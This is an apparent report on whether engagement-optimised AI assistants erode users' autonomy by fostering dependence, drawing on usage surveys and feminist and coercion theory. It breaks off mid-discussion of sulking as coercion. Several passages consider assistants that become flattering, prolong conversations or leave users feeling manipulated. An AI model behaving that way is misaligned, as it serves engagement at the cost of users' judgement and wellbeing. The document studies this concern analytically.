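# Can engagement-optimised AI assistants erode user autonomy through dependence rather than coercion?

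## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. People use them mostly to look things up and get work done, but many also turn to them for comfort, company or advice on what to do with their lives. An assistant is "engagement-optimised" if a company trains or designs it to increase use, return visits or immediate approval. Critics worry that such an assistant could reduce its users' autonomy, meaning their ability to direct their own lives.

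The worry that an AI assistant could erode autonomy without coercion seems odd at first, because most familiar ways of losing control over one's life involve coercion, for example by a violent husband or a loan shark. Suppose a nurse starts using an assistant to tidy up her emails. After some months she asks it how to answer her sister, then whether her boyfriend treats her well, then whether to leave nursing. Nobody has threatened her. She likes the app, its advice is often good, and she could delete it tonight. But a year later she no longer decides anything important before asking it, and she usually adopts its view. She may have lost something, or she may just have found a good adviser.

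Liking an assistant doesn't quite prove that one has chosen it freely, so a sceptic can't settle the matter by saying that the nurse likes hers and should be left alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* entry illustrates the difficulty with a hypnotist. If a person counts as autonomous whenever she approves of her own desires, she still counts as autonomous after a hypnotist has planted that approval, which seems wrong. Nobody has hypnotised the nurse, but if a company tuned the assistant until people liked it, her liking it is weaker evidence that she chose it freely.

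The claim that "she can stop at any time" also needs some care. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults in which 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, though 70% thought that avoiding exposure to AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to. But exposure presumably includes AI that people encounter through employers or search engines, so the 70% figure has little bearing on whether someone can stop using a chatbot she has grown fond of.

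### Five terms

Autonomy means forming one's own values and judgements and acting on them. A man who thinks over what he owes to animals, concludes that he should stop eating meat, and then stops has exercised autonomy, whether or not his conclusion is right. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and did not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means that the person has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out their choices. Both depend on competence, the ability to understand, plan and control oneself. The nurse could lose some of her competence while her values stayed entirely her own, or keep her competence while her values became less her own. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between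 people and AI, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and philosophers disagree about how far a person's autonomy consists in their relations to others.

Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that makes the consequences of refusing too severe. A landlord coerces his tenant when he threatens to evict her unless she drops her complaint about the damp. People disagree about where hard bargaining ends and coercion begins, especially in close relationships. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the other person's judgement, so it needs no force or threat. For example, a brother who wants a loan from his sister brings up their late mother just before he asks, knowing that his sister can't think clearly about their mother.

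Reliance on an AI system is regular use of it for a task, a decision or emotional support. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce or cannot function well without. For example, a driver who follows a phone map to work every morning relies on it. He depends on it if he can't find his way home without it in a town where he has driven for years.

The worry about engagement-optimised assistants applies even if they never coerce or manipulate anyone. The nurse could get honest advice every time and still lose the habit of deciding. This makes the worry harder to dismiss but also harder to prove, since there may be no single bad act to point to.

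### How companies make assistants and companions

Bengio and colleagues describe how an assistant is made in stages. Developers first gather and filter a huge amount of text and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, a model learns general information and patterns from billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next word. The resulting base model does not yet work well as an assistant, so developers post-train it. They train it on chosen examples, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from checking that the answer is right. A question such as "should I leave him?" has no such check, so developers can have people rate the model's answers and train it to give the kind they prefer. This usually involves a second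 model, called a preference model, that predicts people's ratings. After release, developers monitor how people use the system, collect their feedback and update it. Human approval can therefore shape an assistant through at least two groups, the raters before release and the users afterwards.

The term "AI companion" is more useful if it covers any conversational system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not anyone built it for that. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for products sold as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. These apps may run on much the same sort of model as a general assistant, but their makers design them to engage people emotionally, often as a friend or partner, and some have tens of millions of active users. A definition based on design leaves out general assistants, even though people sometimes form relationships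 with them unintentionally in the course of ordinary work.

Most people get whatever manner a company gives its assistant. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked people who use a chatbot at least weekly whether they typically adjust its tone, for example to make it friendlier or more cynical. About three quarters said they leave the default alone.

### How many people use AI for support or advice

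Published figures run from 2% to about a third, mostly because researchers count different things.

The most careful general survey for the United States is probably *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which covered 5,119 adults in February. About half use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use them to find information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five has used one for emotional support or advice.

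Surveys with broader definitions count more people. In May the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with general assistants. Newsday reports that this category included entertainment as well as relationship advice and romantic chats, and that the share was almost 40% among adults under 50. A poll by the health research organisation KFF asked only about mental health and found that 16% of adults had used AI for it in the past year. WBUR, the Boston radio station, attributes the shortage of solid estimates to the lack of a clear definition of psychological support. Somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of American adults have probably taken personal or emotional matters to an AI system, and the share is probably higher among the young.

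British figures look higher. Of the weekly users Enock and Margetts surveyed, 31% use a chatbot for personal and emotional support at least occasionally, or about a fifth of the whole sample of 2,002, and 12% do so very often. But their respondents were more likely than the general public to have used a chatbot. They came from an online panel in which 93% had done so, compared with 58% nationally in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite. A fifth of the sample had tried a companion app, but only about 1.5% used one daily. According to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,000 people found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes within a year and only 5% had used bots built as friends or romantic partners. If that is right, most of this use happens on general assistants.

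Counts of conversations give much smaller numbers than the surveys. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. They found roughly 38,000, or 6%. Health and careers made up over half of these, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers, using a narrower category in 2025, put 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations under relationships, feelings and personal reflection. These figures are consistent with the surveys, because someone who uses an assistant every day for work and once a month for relationship advice would answer "yes" to a pollster, even though only about one in thirty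 of their conversations is personal. Anthropic also concedes that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI sought mental health help from it. A higher share, almost half, of users in severe psychological distress did so.

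These figures measure reliance at most, and dependence is much harder to measure. The Imagining the Digital Future Center questioned 1,000 of its social and emotional users in more detail, and 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Asked about losing the chance to talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Most (59%) would still rather talk to friends or family, while 11% would rather talk to the AI. A separate poll from the same centre, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), found that 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

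These self-reports are hard to interpret. People also say they watch too much television, and someone who has been manipulated well may never notice. Bengio and colleagues cite a much lower figure, an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The two percentages differ by a factor of 260 because the first records mild self-criticism about thinking, while the second is a company's count of people whose messages suggest a strong bond. Even the lower percentage would mean about a million people among 700 million weekly users.

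### The claim as a chain

Put step by step, the claim that these products erode autonomy goes like this:

1. An engagement objective shapes how the assistant behaves, for instance by making it more flattering or more inclined to prolong a conversation.
2. That behaviour leads people to become attached to the assistant, or to delegate tasks and decisions to it.
3. The attachment or delegation hardens into dependence.
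4. Dependence leaves people directing less of their own lives.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. Training is imprecise, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, the objective that developers write down often captures only part of what they intend. A company might aim for engagement and get something else, or aim for helpfulness and get flattery. Flattery may just irritate people. Many users never become attached because they want help with practical tasks, such as writing spreadsheet formulas. About two in three of the weekly users in Enock and Margetts's sample seek personal support from a chatbot very rarely or never. Novelty also wears off. Of those in the sample who had tried a companion app, 31% had used one only once or twice.

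An assistant that was never optimised for engagement might create just as much dependence simply by being very good. Any harm from that dependence would be real, but engagement optimisation would not be the cause, and forbidding companies to pursue engagement would do little to prevent it. To show that engagement optimisation is at fault, researchers therefore need to compare an optimised assistant with a similar product that its makers tuned differently, since evidence that people depend on AI systems is not enough by itself.

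The inference from dependence to lost autonomy often fails, though it is the step people most readily take for granted. A man with diabetes depends on his doctor, and directs far more of his life than he could without her. Partners come to depend on each other for managing money or for comfort, and few would call it a loss. The driver who can't get home without his phone still decides where to go. Philosophers have criticised the ideal of autonomy for overlooking how much everybody depends on other people, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most who defend it now say that social ties and self-determination are compatible. Bengio and colleagues add that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by giving people the confidence to act of their own accord, though they leave open whether a bond with a chatbot counts as one. Anyone who thinks the nurse has lost autonomy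 therefore has to show that she now does less of the valuing and judging herself, or can no longer act on what she concludes. Showing that she would struggle without her assistant is not enough.

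## What counts as losing part of one's autonomy

Whether the nurse still does her own valuing and judging depends on what "her own" means. Everyone learns values from other people and most people take advice, so it can't mean "free of anybody's influence". Feminist philosophers have probably worked hardest on this question. They wanted to know how a woman can gladly run her life by her husband's wishes, under no threat, and still seem to be missing something. Contented users of an AI assistant raise much the same puzzle.

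### Why feminists rejected self-sufficiency

Immanuel Kant thought that people are autonomous when their reason gives them the moral law, independently of their particular desires. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own social position, talents or aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminists typically reject the view of the person behind both theories, because actual people make decisions as members of families, classes and races. They also question whether the self-sufficiency of the "self-made man" is worth admiring. They argue that if being a woman involves valuing close relationships, and being autonomous requires giving them up, then women lose the social and political advantages of being considered autonomous.

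In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminism and the self, the American philosopher Diana Meyers lists further mistakes, such as assuming that people can see what they want simply by looking inside themselves, or that reason reliably corrects for the harmful attitudes they absorb from society.

Early feminist writers were therefore suspicious of the whole concept of autonomy. From the 1980s, others revised it, partly because they needed it to explain how oppression affects people's choices. Their accounts, known as relational autonomy, hold that a person's relations to others cause or partly constitute autonomy. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, for instance, argued that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones are what enable people to be autonomous.

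### The Deferential Wife and the fox

Thomas Hill, another American philosopher, invented the Deferential Wife (1973), a case widely debated in this field. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career without giving much weight to her own friendships. He does not defer to her on other matters in return. She seldom forms aims or values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

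In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett simplifies Hill's example by assuming that nobody threatens the wife, divorce would not ruin her, and her other options are decent. Garnett admits that this is unrealistic, because many women who accept an unequal marriage are choosing the best of several bad options. But their problem is external, like that of a mugging victim. If the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy even when her options are good, the explanation must be in her attitudes or in the relationship itself.

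The other standard test is whether a preference is adaptive, meaning that it has shrunk to fit what a person can get. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he never wanted them. Elster thought the process was unconscious, which distinguishes it from changing one's mind after learning something new. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a real case, an Indian woman called Vasanti who stayed with a violent husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was bad, but also that women have to put up with it. A man who spends his evenings with a companion app and concludes that he never much liked company might have an adaptive preference. He might also have learned something true about himself, and even he would find it hard to tell which.

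These cases are hard because philosophers who consider the wife fully autonomous have difficulty saying what is wrong, while those who don't are telling a competent adult that her settled view of her own life doesn't count.

### Two ways of dividing the theories

On a procedural account, autonomy depends on how a person arrives at a preference. A preference is her own if she has reflected on it in the right way, or would accept it if she did, whatever its content. A substantive account adds conditions that involve values. Strong versions exclude some preferences because of their content, so nobody can autonomously choose slavery or subservience. Hill takes this view of the wife in his example, who he says fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Weak versions exclude no preferences but require a person to have a certain attitude towards herself, such as self-respect or self-trust.

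Theories also differ over how autonomy depends on other people. On a causal account, other people, such as teachers, help or hinder the development of the abilities that make someone autonomous. On a constitutive account, a person's relations or social conditions are part of her autonomy itself. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) takes an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana, in which two women come to accept life as a submissive housewife through exactly the same psychological process, but only one of them lives in a society where she could leave. On a constitutive account such as Oshana's, the woman who could leave is more autonomous, even though the two women do not differ psychologically.

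If autonomy is only causally relational, researchers who want to show that an assistant has eroded a user's autonomy would have to find some change in the user, such as a weaker ability to reflect. If autonomy is constitutively relational, a change in her circumstances could be enough, for instance if a company gained real control over an important part of her life.

Neither procedural nor substantive theorists have won the debate, and Garnett has a good explanation of why. If autonomy means government by one's real self, a deferential wife may be governing herself, because people vary so much that a real self can contain almost anything, including a sincere wish to serve. If instead her deference defeats her autonomy because it rests on false values, somebody has to explain why governing oneself badly amounts to not governing oneself at all, when countries can govern themselves badly without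 losing their independence.

### Approving of one's own motives

The least demanding accounts avoid most of this. For the philosopher Uma Narayan, a choice is autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. Sarah Buss similarly treats people as autonomous unless an affliction such as severe pain, anxiety or depression distorts their reasoning. Narayan wanted to limit the state's excuses for interfering, and she objected to descriptions of women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She wrote about the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in seclusion and veil in public. The women know that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them.

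A minimal view of autonomy is sensible for a court, but it is too coarse to capture a gradual loss, since a person can hand over a great deal to an assistant and still be a normal adult. The view may still count some heavy users of assistants as less autonomous, because people in severe distress are especially likely to turn to AI for help. But in those cases the distress reduces their autonomy, and the assistant might ease or worsen that distress.

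In Harry Frankfurt's influential theory, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly, meaning roughly that she wants to have it and is not divided about it. A smoker who hates his craving does not meet this condition, but the Deferential Wife and the hypnotist's victim easily do, because they have no doubts. Catriona Mackenzie, writing in Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), also objects to requiring wholeheartedness, on the grounds that ambivalence is an inescapable part of becoming who one is.

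John Christman tried to repair the theory by taking into account how a person's desires were formed. On his test, a desire is authentically someone's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. This test seems well suited to a product that a company has tuned until people like it. Some users would be disgusted to learn how the company had produced their fondness for the product, and others would not mind. But not minding may be weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. Paul Benson's counterexample is a successful eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she might review how she acquired them and approve.

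Marilyn Friedman keeps the procedural approach and gives reflection a larger role. On her account, people act autonomously when they act on wants they have reflectively endorsed. Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own desire or habit after thinking about it, and the thinking can include feelings and imagination. Even a woman who stays with an abusive husband could be acting autonomously, if she cares most deeply about her religious view of marriage. Friedman warns that reflection is less likely to be reliable in such conditions. She also thinks autonomy comes in degrees above a threshold, so this woman meets the threshold but is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

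Partial autonomy is autonomy that a person has to some degree, in some areas of life or at some times. People can lose part of their autonomy while keeping the rest. This makes the question about assistants much easier to answer, because nobody has to show that a user has lost all autonomy.

### Autonomy as a set of skills

Meyers gives the most useful account of the parts of autonomy. In an early paper she wrote that autonomous people do what they "really" want, which may differ from what they happen to want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that they use a repertoire of skills, which she calls autonomy competency, for self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. Roughly, they find out what they feel and care about, decide what sort of person to be, and act on it. In her view, the authentic self is whatever collection of traits emerges, and keeps changing,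 as they do this, rather than a true self already inside them waiting to be discovered.

If a person's real wants take shape partly through working them out, then someone who stops using the skills to do this may lose those skills and also have fewer settled wants for an assistant to serve.

People can also be stronger in some autonomy skills than in others. Meyers thinks Western women are brought up to be emotionally receptive, which tends to strengthen their self-discovery but weaken their self-definition and self-direction. She thinks men's upbringing tends to do the reverse. In a passage Khader quotes, she writes that women raised mainly to care for others learn to be "dependent on others for approval and direction". People can recover such skills too. Meyers, writing about female genital cutting, praised education programmes that had women explore their feelings about sexuality, or imagine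 the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. These programmes exercised the women's introspection and imagination, and let them reach their own conclusions.

Meyers also distinguishes episodic from programmatic autonomy. Episodic autonomy is the capacity to decide in particular situations, such as whether to go to a party. Programmatic autonomy is the capacity to decide the large questions that give a life its direction, such as whether to have children or which career to pursue. A girl who grows up thinking that marriage is her only possible future may show excellent judgement about everything within that future. She has a good deal of episodic autonomy but much less programmatic autonomy. Mackenzie's chapter instead uses "programmatic" for autonomy in one area of life, such as money, work or family, and "global" for autonomy over a whole life. Both distinctions are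 helpful because someone can manage her finances very independently and still have no say over where her life is going.

In her own chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, Meyers argues that values can enter a theory of autonomy in two ways. Some theories use values to specify what autonomous people should choose. Susan Babbitt's is one, and Meyers takes it to imply that members of marginalised groups who have the talent for medical research can't autonomously become pharmacists instead. Other theories use values only to describe how autonomous people choose, as even rational choice theory does when it requires consistency. Meyers puts her own view in the second group. She doubts that anyone can infer a lack of autonomy from the mere fact that a woman complies with a feminine norm. By the same reasoning, nobody can infer it from the mere fact that a man consults an assistant forty times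 a day.

Meyers's critics reply that a skilled person can use all her skills to serve norms that harm her. Meyers partly concedes this, saying that a self that runs smoothly might still need a "drastic overhaul". She also thinks that people need self-respect to exercise the skills, which makes her less neutral than she first appears. Neither point matters much here, because the worry about assistants is that people will stop exercising the skills, and Meyers's theory makes it possible to say which skill has weakened and how far.

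### Answering for oneself

According to Andrea Westlund, an autonomous person is ready to consider and answer other people's criticisms of the commitments that guide what she does. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. One will discuss it with critics, though they don't persuade her, and the other will not. Only the first is autonomous in Westlund's sense. The Deferential Wife almost certainly isn't autonomous by this standard, because if she answers critics at all, she gives her husband's reasons.

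This view makes autonomy depend on dialogue even for someone who is alone. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, had already built a dialogical model on Meyers's account of skills, to answer the complaint that the ethics of care has no place for autonomy. Mackenzie adds that people need not answer to everyone or persuade anyone, but they must be willing to explain themselves and sometimes to change their minds. The obvious weakness is that confident people can fluently defend norms that hurt them. Benson's student, for example, could probably defend her beauty routine this way.

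Other philosophers think autonomy also requires trusting oneself. Benson describes a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him, and his view fits the medicine of the day, so she comes to doubt her own competence even though nobody has threatened her. She can reason as well as before, but she no longer thinks she is entitled to rely on her reasoning.

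Carolyn McLeod adds the qualification that autonomy requires justified self-trust. A man who wrongly thinks he writes wonderful apologies gains no autonomy from his confidence. Presumably, someone who correctly judges that he needs help with apologies, and gets it, loses no autonomy by admitting that he needs it.

### Power over one's own life

All of these accounts concern a person's psychology, even where they bring in other people. Oshana thinks that is a mistake. In her view, people are autonomous when they actually have power and authority over the matters that give their lives direction. A medieval serf lacked autonomy, however content he was, because his lord controlled the routine business of his life. A newly released prisoner is autonomous even if he would rather go back. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy, according to Oshana, because she is subservient, whether or not she wants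 to be. Oshana's concern is close to the idea of domination, which means being subject to another person's unchecked power over one's choices, even if that person never uses it.

Her view explains why a contented serf still lacks autonomy. But it also implies that people under severe oppression don't govern themselves, which seems wrong, since they often make plans, hold firm commitments and resist.

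Khader makes a more practical objection. A main purpose of the concept of autonomy is to protect people from paternalism, in which others override their choices for their own good. If decent social conditions are part of autonomy, then oppressed people have less of it by definition, and the protection is weakest for those who most need it. Worse, others could claim to increase someone's autonomy by forcing her to have better opportunities. Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and stays agreeable because her career depends on it, though by now she also enjoys it. A ban on such expectations might widen women's options in the long run, but it would take away something Lydia cares about. If we treat opportunities and self-government as two parts of one good, we overlook this loss, because a gain in opportunity appears to make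 up for it.

Khader also argues that the constitutive accounts are a bad guide for people like Lydia. She would damage her career if she followed advice to act as an autonomous person would in a fair society, and she would help to keep the beauty norms going if she followed advice to seize whatever counts as an opportunity in her actual one.

The objection does not apply to all relational accounts. Khader exempts Westlund's, because a readiness to answer for oneself is a feature of the person. The objection does apply to an argument people may be tempted to make about AI. Suppose a lonely woman talks to an assistant every night because she can't afford a therapist. If her lack of alternatives makes her choice less than autonomous, a regulator might feel entitled to take the assistant away, leaving her with neither. It is better to say that she chose sensibly from poor options, and that somebody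 ought to improve them.

Mackenzie tries to keep what is right in Oshana's view by splitting autonomy into three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices.
- Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that fit one's own identity and values.
- Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to do both, which involves answering for oneself, self-trust and recognition from others.

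A person can be strong on one dimension of autonomy and weak on another, and the relevant threshold may vary with context. Mackenzie denies that low autonomy justifies interference. She argues that if social conditions have weakened someone's capacities, the remedy is to reform those conditions and support the person.

Khader replies that this works only if self-governance outweighs the other dimensions whenever they conflict, and that if it does, it looks like the true core of autonomy after all. She seems right about decisions to override someone, since those require ranking the dimensions. But describing what a person has lost doesn't require a ranking, and keeping the dimensions separate helps with that description.

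### Ghost-written lives

Garnett also concludes that the Deferential Wife lacks something, but by a different argument. Self-rule requires at least that others don't rule you, so Garnett looks at what the wife treats as a reason rather than at whether her motives are really hers. She buys the dress because her husband wants her to, and if he had wanted a different one, she would have had just as weighty a reason to buy that. Garnett calls this practical deference, a disposition to treat the fact that another person wants something as an especially weighty reason, in itself, to bring it about, whatever it is. The wife has adopted without any threat the same attitude that a robber's victim takes under threat. The victim has a strong reason to do whatever the robber wants, whether that is handing over her purse or standing on one leg.

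Garnett distinguishes deferring to someone's wishes from trusting their judgement and from acting out of love. A patient who takes the medicine his doctor recommends is following her judgement, not her wishes. Suppose he learns that she has a grudge against him and recommended medicine X to hurt him, while privately judging that medicine Y would suit him best. If he trusts her expertise, he will take Y. A daughter who takes in her elderly father because it is best for him acts out of love, but if she does it simply because he wants it, she is obeying him. Garnett also imagines a Doting Wife, who puts her husband's interests far above her own while he does not do the same for her. Her marriage is unjust and exploitative, but her devotion alone does not mean she lacks autonomy, or else every devoted parent of a baby would lack it.

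Garnett accepts that the wife may still have chosen her deference freely. A woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier can freely enlist, and then has to follow orders. She has second-order autonomy, because she chose this life, but less first-order autonomy within it. Similarly, a young man who wants to be an architect might take over the family farm because he thinks it proper to obey his father. He chose to obey, but his father decided what he would do with his life. Garnett describes his life as partly "ghost-written", like the work of a novelist who chooses to follow somebody else's plot.

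This account of the wife is persuasive, and it explains why people want to say both that she runs her life and that she doesn't. But the argument about ghost-written lives can't settle the question about assistants, even though assistants are literally ghost-writers. People who follow an assistant's advice mostly do so because they think the advice is good, as patients do with doctors, and not to satisfy the assistant's desires, if it has any. This report uses "deference" more broadly than Garnett does, to include letting another's judgement settle what one believes, values or does. Garnett grants that deferring to someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, but offers no theory of when it does.

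Time may also matter. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that autonomy extends over time and into the future, and that seeing it this way helps show whether deference is compatible with it. An apprentice who does as she's told for two years and then sets up on her own has presumably not lost any autonomy.

### A year of drafted messages

Suppose that for a year a man has had an assistant draft every difficult message to his partner, including his apologies, his complaint about her mother, and his reply when she asked whether they should move in together. He describes what has happened, reads the draft, perhaps changes a word, and sends it. The drafts are kind and the couple quarrel less. He has thought about the habit and approves of it, because he has always been clumsy with words and thinks she deserves better.

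He used to find out what he felt by struggling with a message for an hour, and would discover halfway through that he was hurt, not angry. Now he often doesn't know what he feels until he has read the assistant's draft. When his partner asks him over dinner what he meant by something, he puts her off and asks the assistant later.

| Account | What decides the matter | What he has lost |
|---|---|---|
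| Minimal view (Narayan, Buss) | Whether he is a competent adult acting without coercion | Nothing |
| Identification (Frankfurt) | Whether he wholeheartedly wants to do this | Nothing |
| Critical reflection (Friedman) | Whether he has reflected on what he does and endorsed it | Nothing as regards the habit; something as regards any message he sends without thinking |
| Strong substantive view (Hill) | Whether he is failing to respect himself as an equal | Probably nothing, since asking for help is not servile |
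| Skills (Meyers) | Whether he still works out what he feels and wants, and acts on it | Some skill in self-discovery, mainly in his relationship |
| Answerability (Westlund) | Whether he is ready to explain and defend what he wrote | His readiness to answer for himself to his partner |
| Actual power (Oshana) | Whether he controls the important matters in his life | Nothing, since he can stop tonight |
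| Three dimensions (Mackenzie) | His opportunities, his skills and his sense of his own authority | Some self-governance and perhaps some self-authorisation, but no self-determination |
| Ghost-written life | Whether he treats another's mere wishes as weighty reasons | Nothing, as long as he is following the assistant's judgement |

Most of the accounts on which he loses nothing depend on whether he approves of what he is doing or whether anyone else controls him, and he approves and is not controlled. He has lost something on the accounts that depend on what he can do or is ready to do for himself. The accounts of Meyers and Westlund fit the worry about assistants best, because that worry is about gradual loss without a threat. On their accounts, the things to look for are whether he can still tell what he feels and whether he can explain his own messages.

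These verdicts depend heavily on the details. Another man with the same record of use might type "tell her I'm hurt that she forgot, but don't make her feel guilty", reject drafts that get it wrong, and be able to explain every line over dinner. He gets help with wording but still does the valuing and judging himself. He has lost nothing of note on any of these accounts, though counting drafted messages would not distinguish him from the first man.

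Whether someone has lost part of his autonomy also depends on where he started, because he can't lose a skill he never had. If the first man had always avoided such conversations, and the drafts gave him words for feelings he had never managed to name, then a year with the assistant may have left him better at self-discovery. In either case, his partner may have a complaint if she believes he writes the messages himself, but it would be about honesty, and he could be dishonest with her while remaining fully autonomous.

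Most of his messages are about small matters, and losing some episodic autonomy over how to apologise for being late does little harm. The reply about moving in matters more. He made that decision himself if he told the assistant that he wanted to say yes and asked for help saying it well. But if he learned from the draft that he was going to say yes, and sent it, he gave up some of his programmatic autonomy, even though the reply took no longer than any other message.

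## When pressure in ordinary relationships is coercion and when it is not

Nobody pressured the man with the drafted messages to hand them over to an assistant. But people who live together often pressure each other, and some of that pressure may be coercion even without threats of violence. The worry about engagement-optimised assistants is supposed to be about dependence rather than coercion, so it helps to know where coercion begins. If a husband can coerce his wife by sulking, perhaps a companion app that acts needy enough can coerce its users too.

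### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that a man coerces a woman into not doing something when he sets out to stop her from doing it, credibly tells her that he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive, and she holds back partly to avoid that consequence. If she defies him, he has only attempted coercion. Nozick left out plain force, such as locking her in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that other writers treat imprisonment as the clearest case of coercion, but threats raise harder questions because they are difficult to tell from offers.

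A travel agent who won't provide a holiday unless the customer pays attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying, just as a robber does. Even "your money or your life" could describe a drug company's offer to a patient who will die without its drug. The difference is presumably that the robber proposes to leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the sellers don't. But that comparison needs a baseline, and philosophers disagree about which one to use.

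The baseline could be what normally happens or what people owe each other. These usually coincide, since people normally walk through parks unharmed and have a right to. Nozick gave an example in which they diverge. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with a normal day but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a human being, and it seems obvious that a slave who does the task is coerced. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case, but that would make it coercive for electricity companies to charge for power, because customers would prefer to get it free.

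Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard work on coercion, uses the moral baseline throughout. In his view, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and gives them no reasonable choice but to comply. Two cases from Tom Dougherty support this. An uncool customer wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In the first case, he threatens to stop coming unless the owner lets him in. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours about the club. Carrying out either threat would cost her $1,000 in profit, so she lets him in. She acts just as voluntarily in both cases, but her consent is valid only in the first.

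Critics of the moral baseline point to a police officer who tells an armed man she will shoot unless he drops his gun. She has every right to make this threat, yet she is surely coercing him. Part of this disagreement probably arises because people use "coercion" to answer different questions. As Kiener explains, a threat to break someone's window may be serious enough to count as wrongful interference, but not serious enough to excuse the victim for killing someone to prevent it, or to invalidate the victim's consent to an operation.

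In a relationship, the question is usually whether one partner's agreement really counts. The moral baseline, which is what partners owe each other, answers this better than what normally happens, because what is normal can shift. If a husband has gone silent for three days after every refusal for years, his silence is normal, and he seems kind when he offers to skip it. The drawback of the moral baseline is that one must first decide what partners owe each other, and couples often quarrel about that.

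### Leaving, sulking and making someone feel guilty

A woman tells her husband that she will leave him unless he stops gambling. Losing her would hurt him more than a punch would, and he may feel that he has no choice. But if she has no duty to stay with a man who gambles away their savings, she hasn't coerced him on the moral baseline. The philosopher Sarah Conly considers such ultimatums permissible if the change bears on the health of the relationship and is not itself immoral. Threatening to stop him from seeing their children would be coercive on that baseline, assuming that he has a right to see them.

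Sulking is a harder case. Patwardhan (2024) argues in *Sulking into Sex* that it can be coercive, drawing heavily on online forum posts in which people, almost all of them women, describe partners who sulk when refused sex. Sulkers withdraw but stay close enough for the other person to notice. They give curt answers, sigh angrily or pointedly look elsewhere. They are angry that they didn't get something they wanted, and hope the other person will provide it or make up for it. Because they say so little, they are difficult to argue with.

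Patwardhan argues that sulking for sex often wrongs a partner even when the partner doesn't give in. The sulker blames her for refusing, although she did nothing wrong. Such blame from someone close tends to make her feel guilty, damages the goodwill between them and leaves her to make peace. She may even come to believe that she had no right to say no.

If she gives in, the question is whether her agreement counts as consent. Patwardhan offers five conditions that together are enough for coercion to undermine it:

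1. She is confident that he will do a certain thing unless she agrees.
2. His doing it would wrong her.
3. He gave her that confidence by his words or conduct, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
4. She agrees because she would rather agree than face it.
5. It is reasonable for her to do so. An ordinary person would find giving in less harmful than facing it or trying another way out, and she has no easy remedy.

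Many sulkers seem to meet all five. They don't need to have planned anything, because recklessness is enough. One woman Patwardhan quotes submitted because her husband would otherwise "sulk for three days and be nasty".

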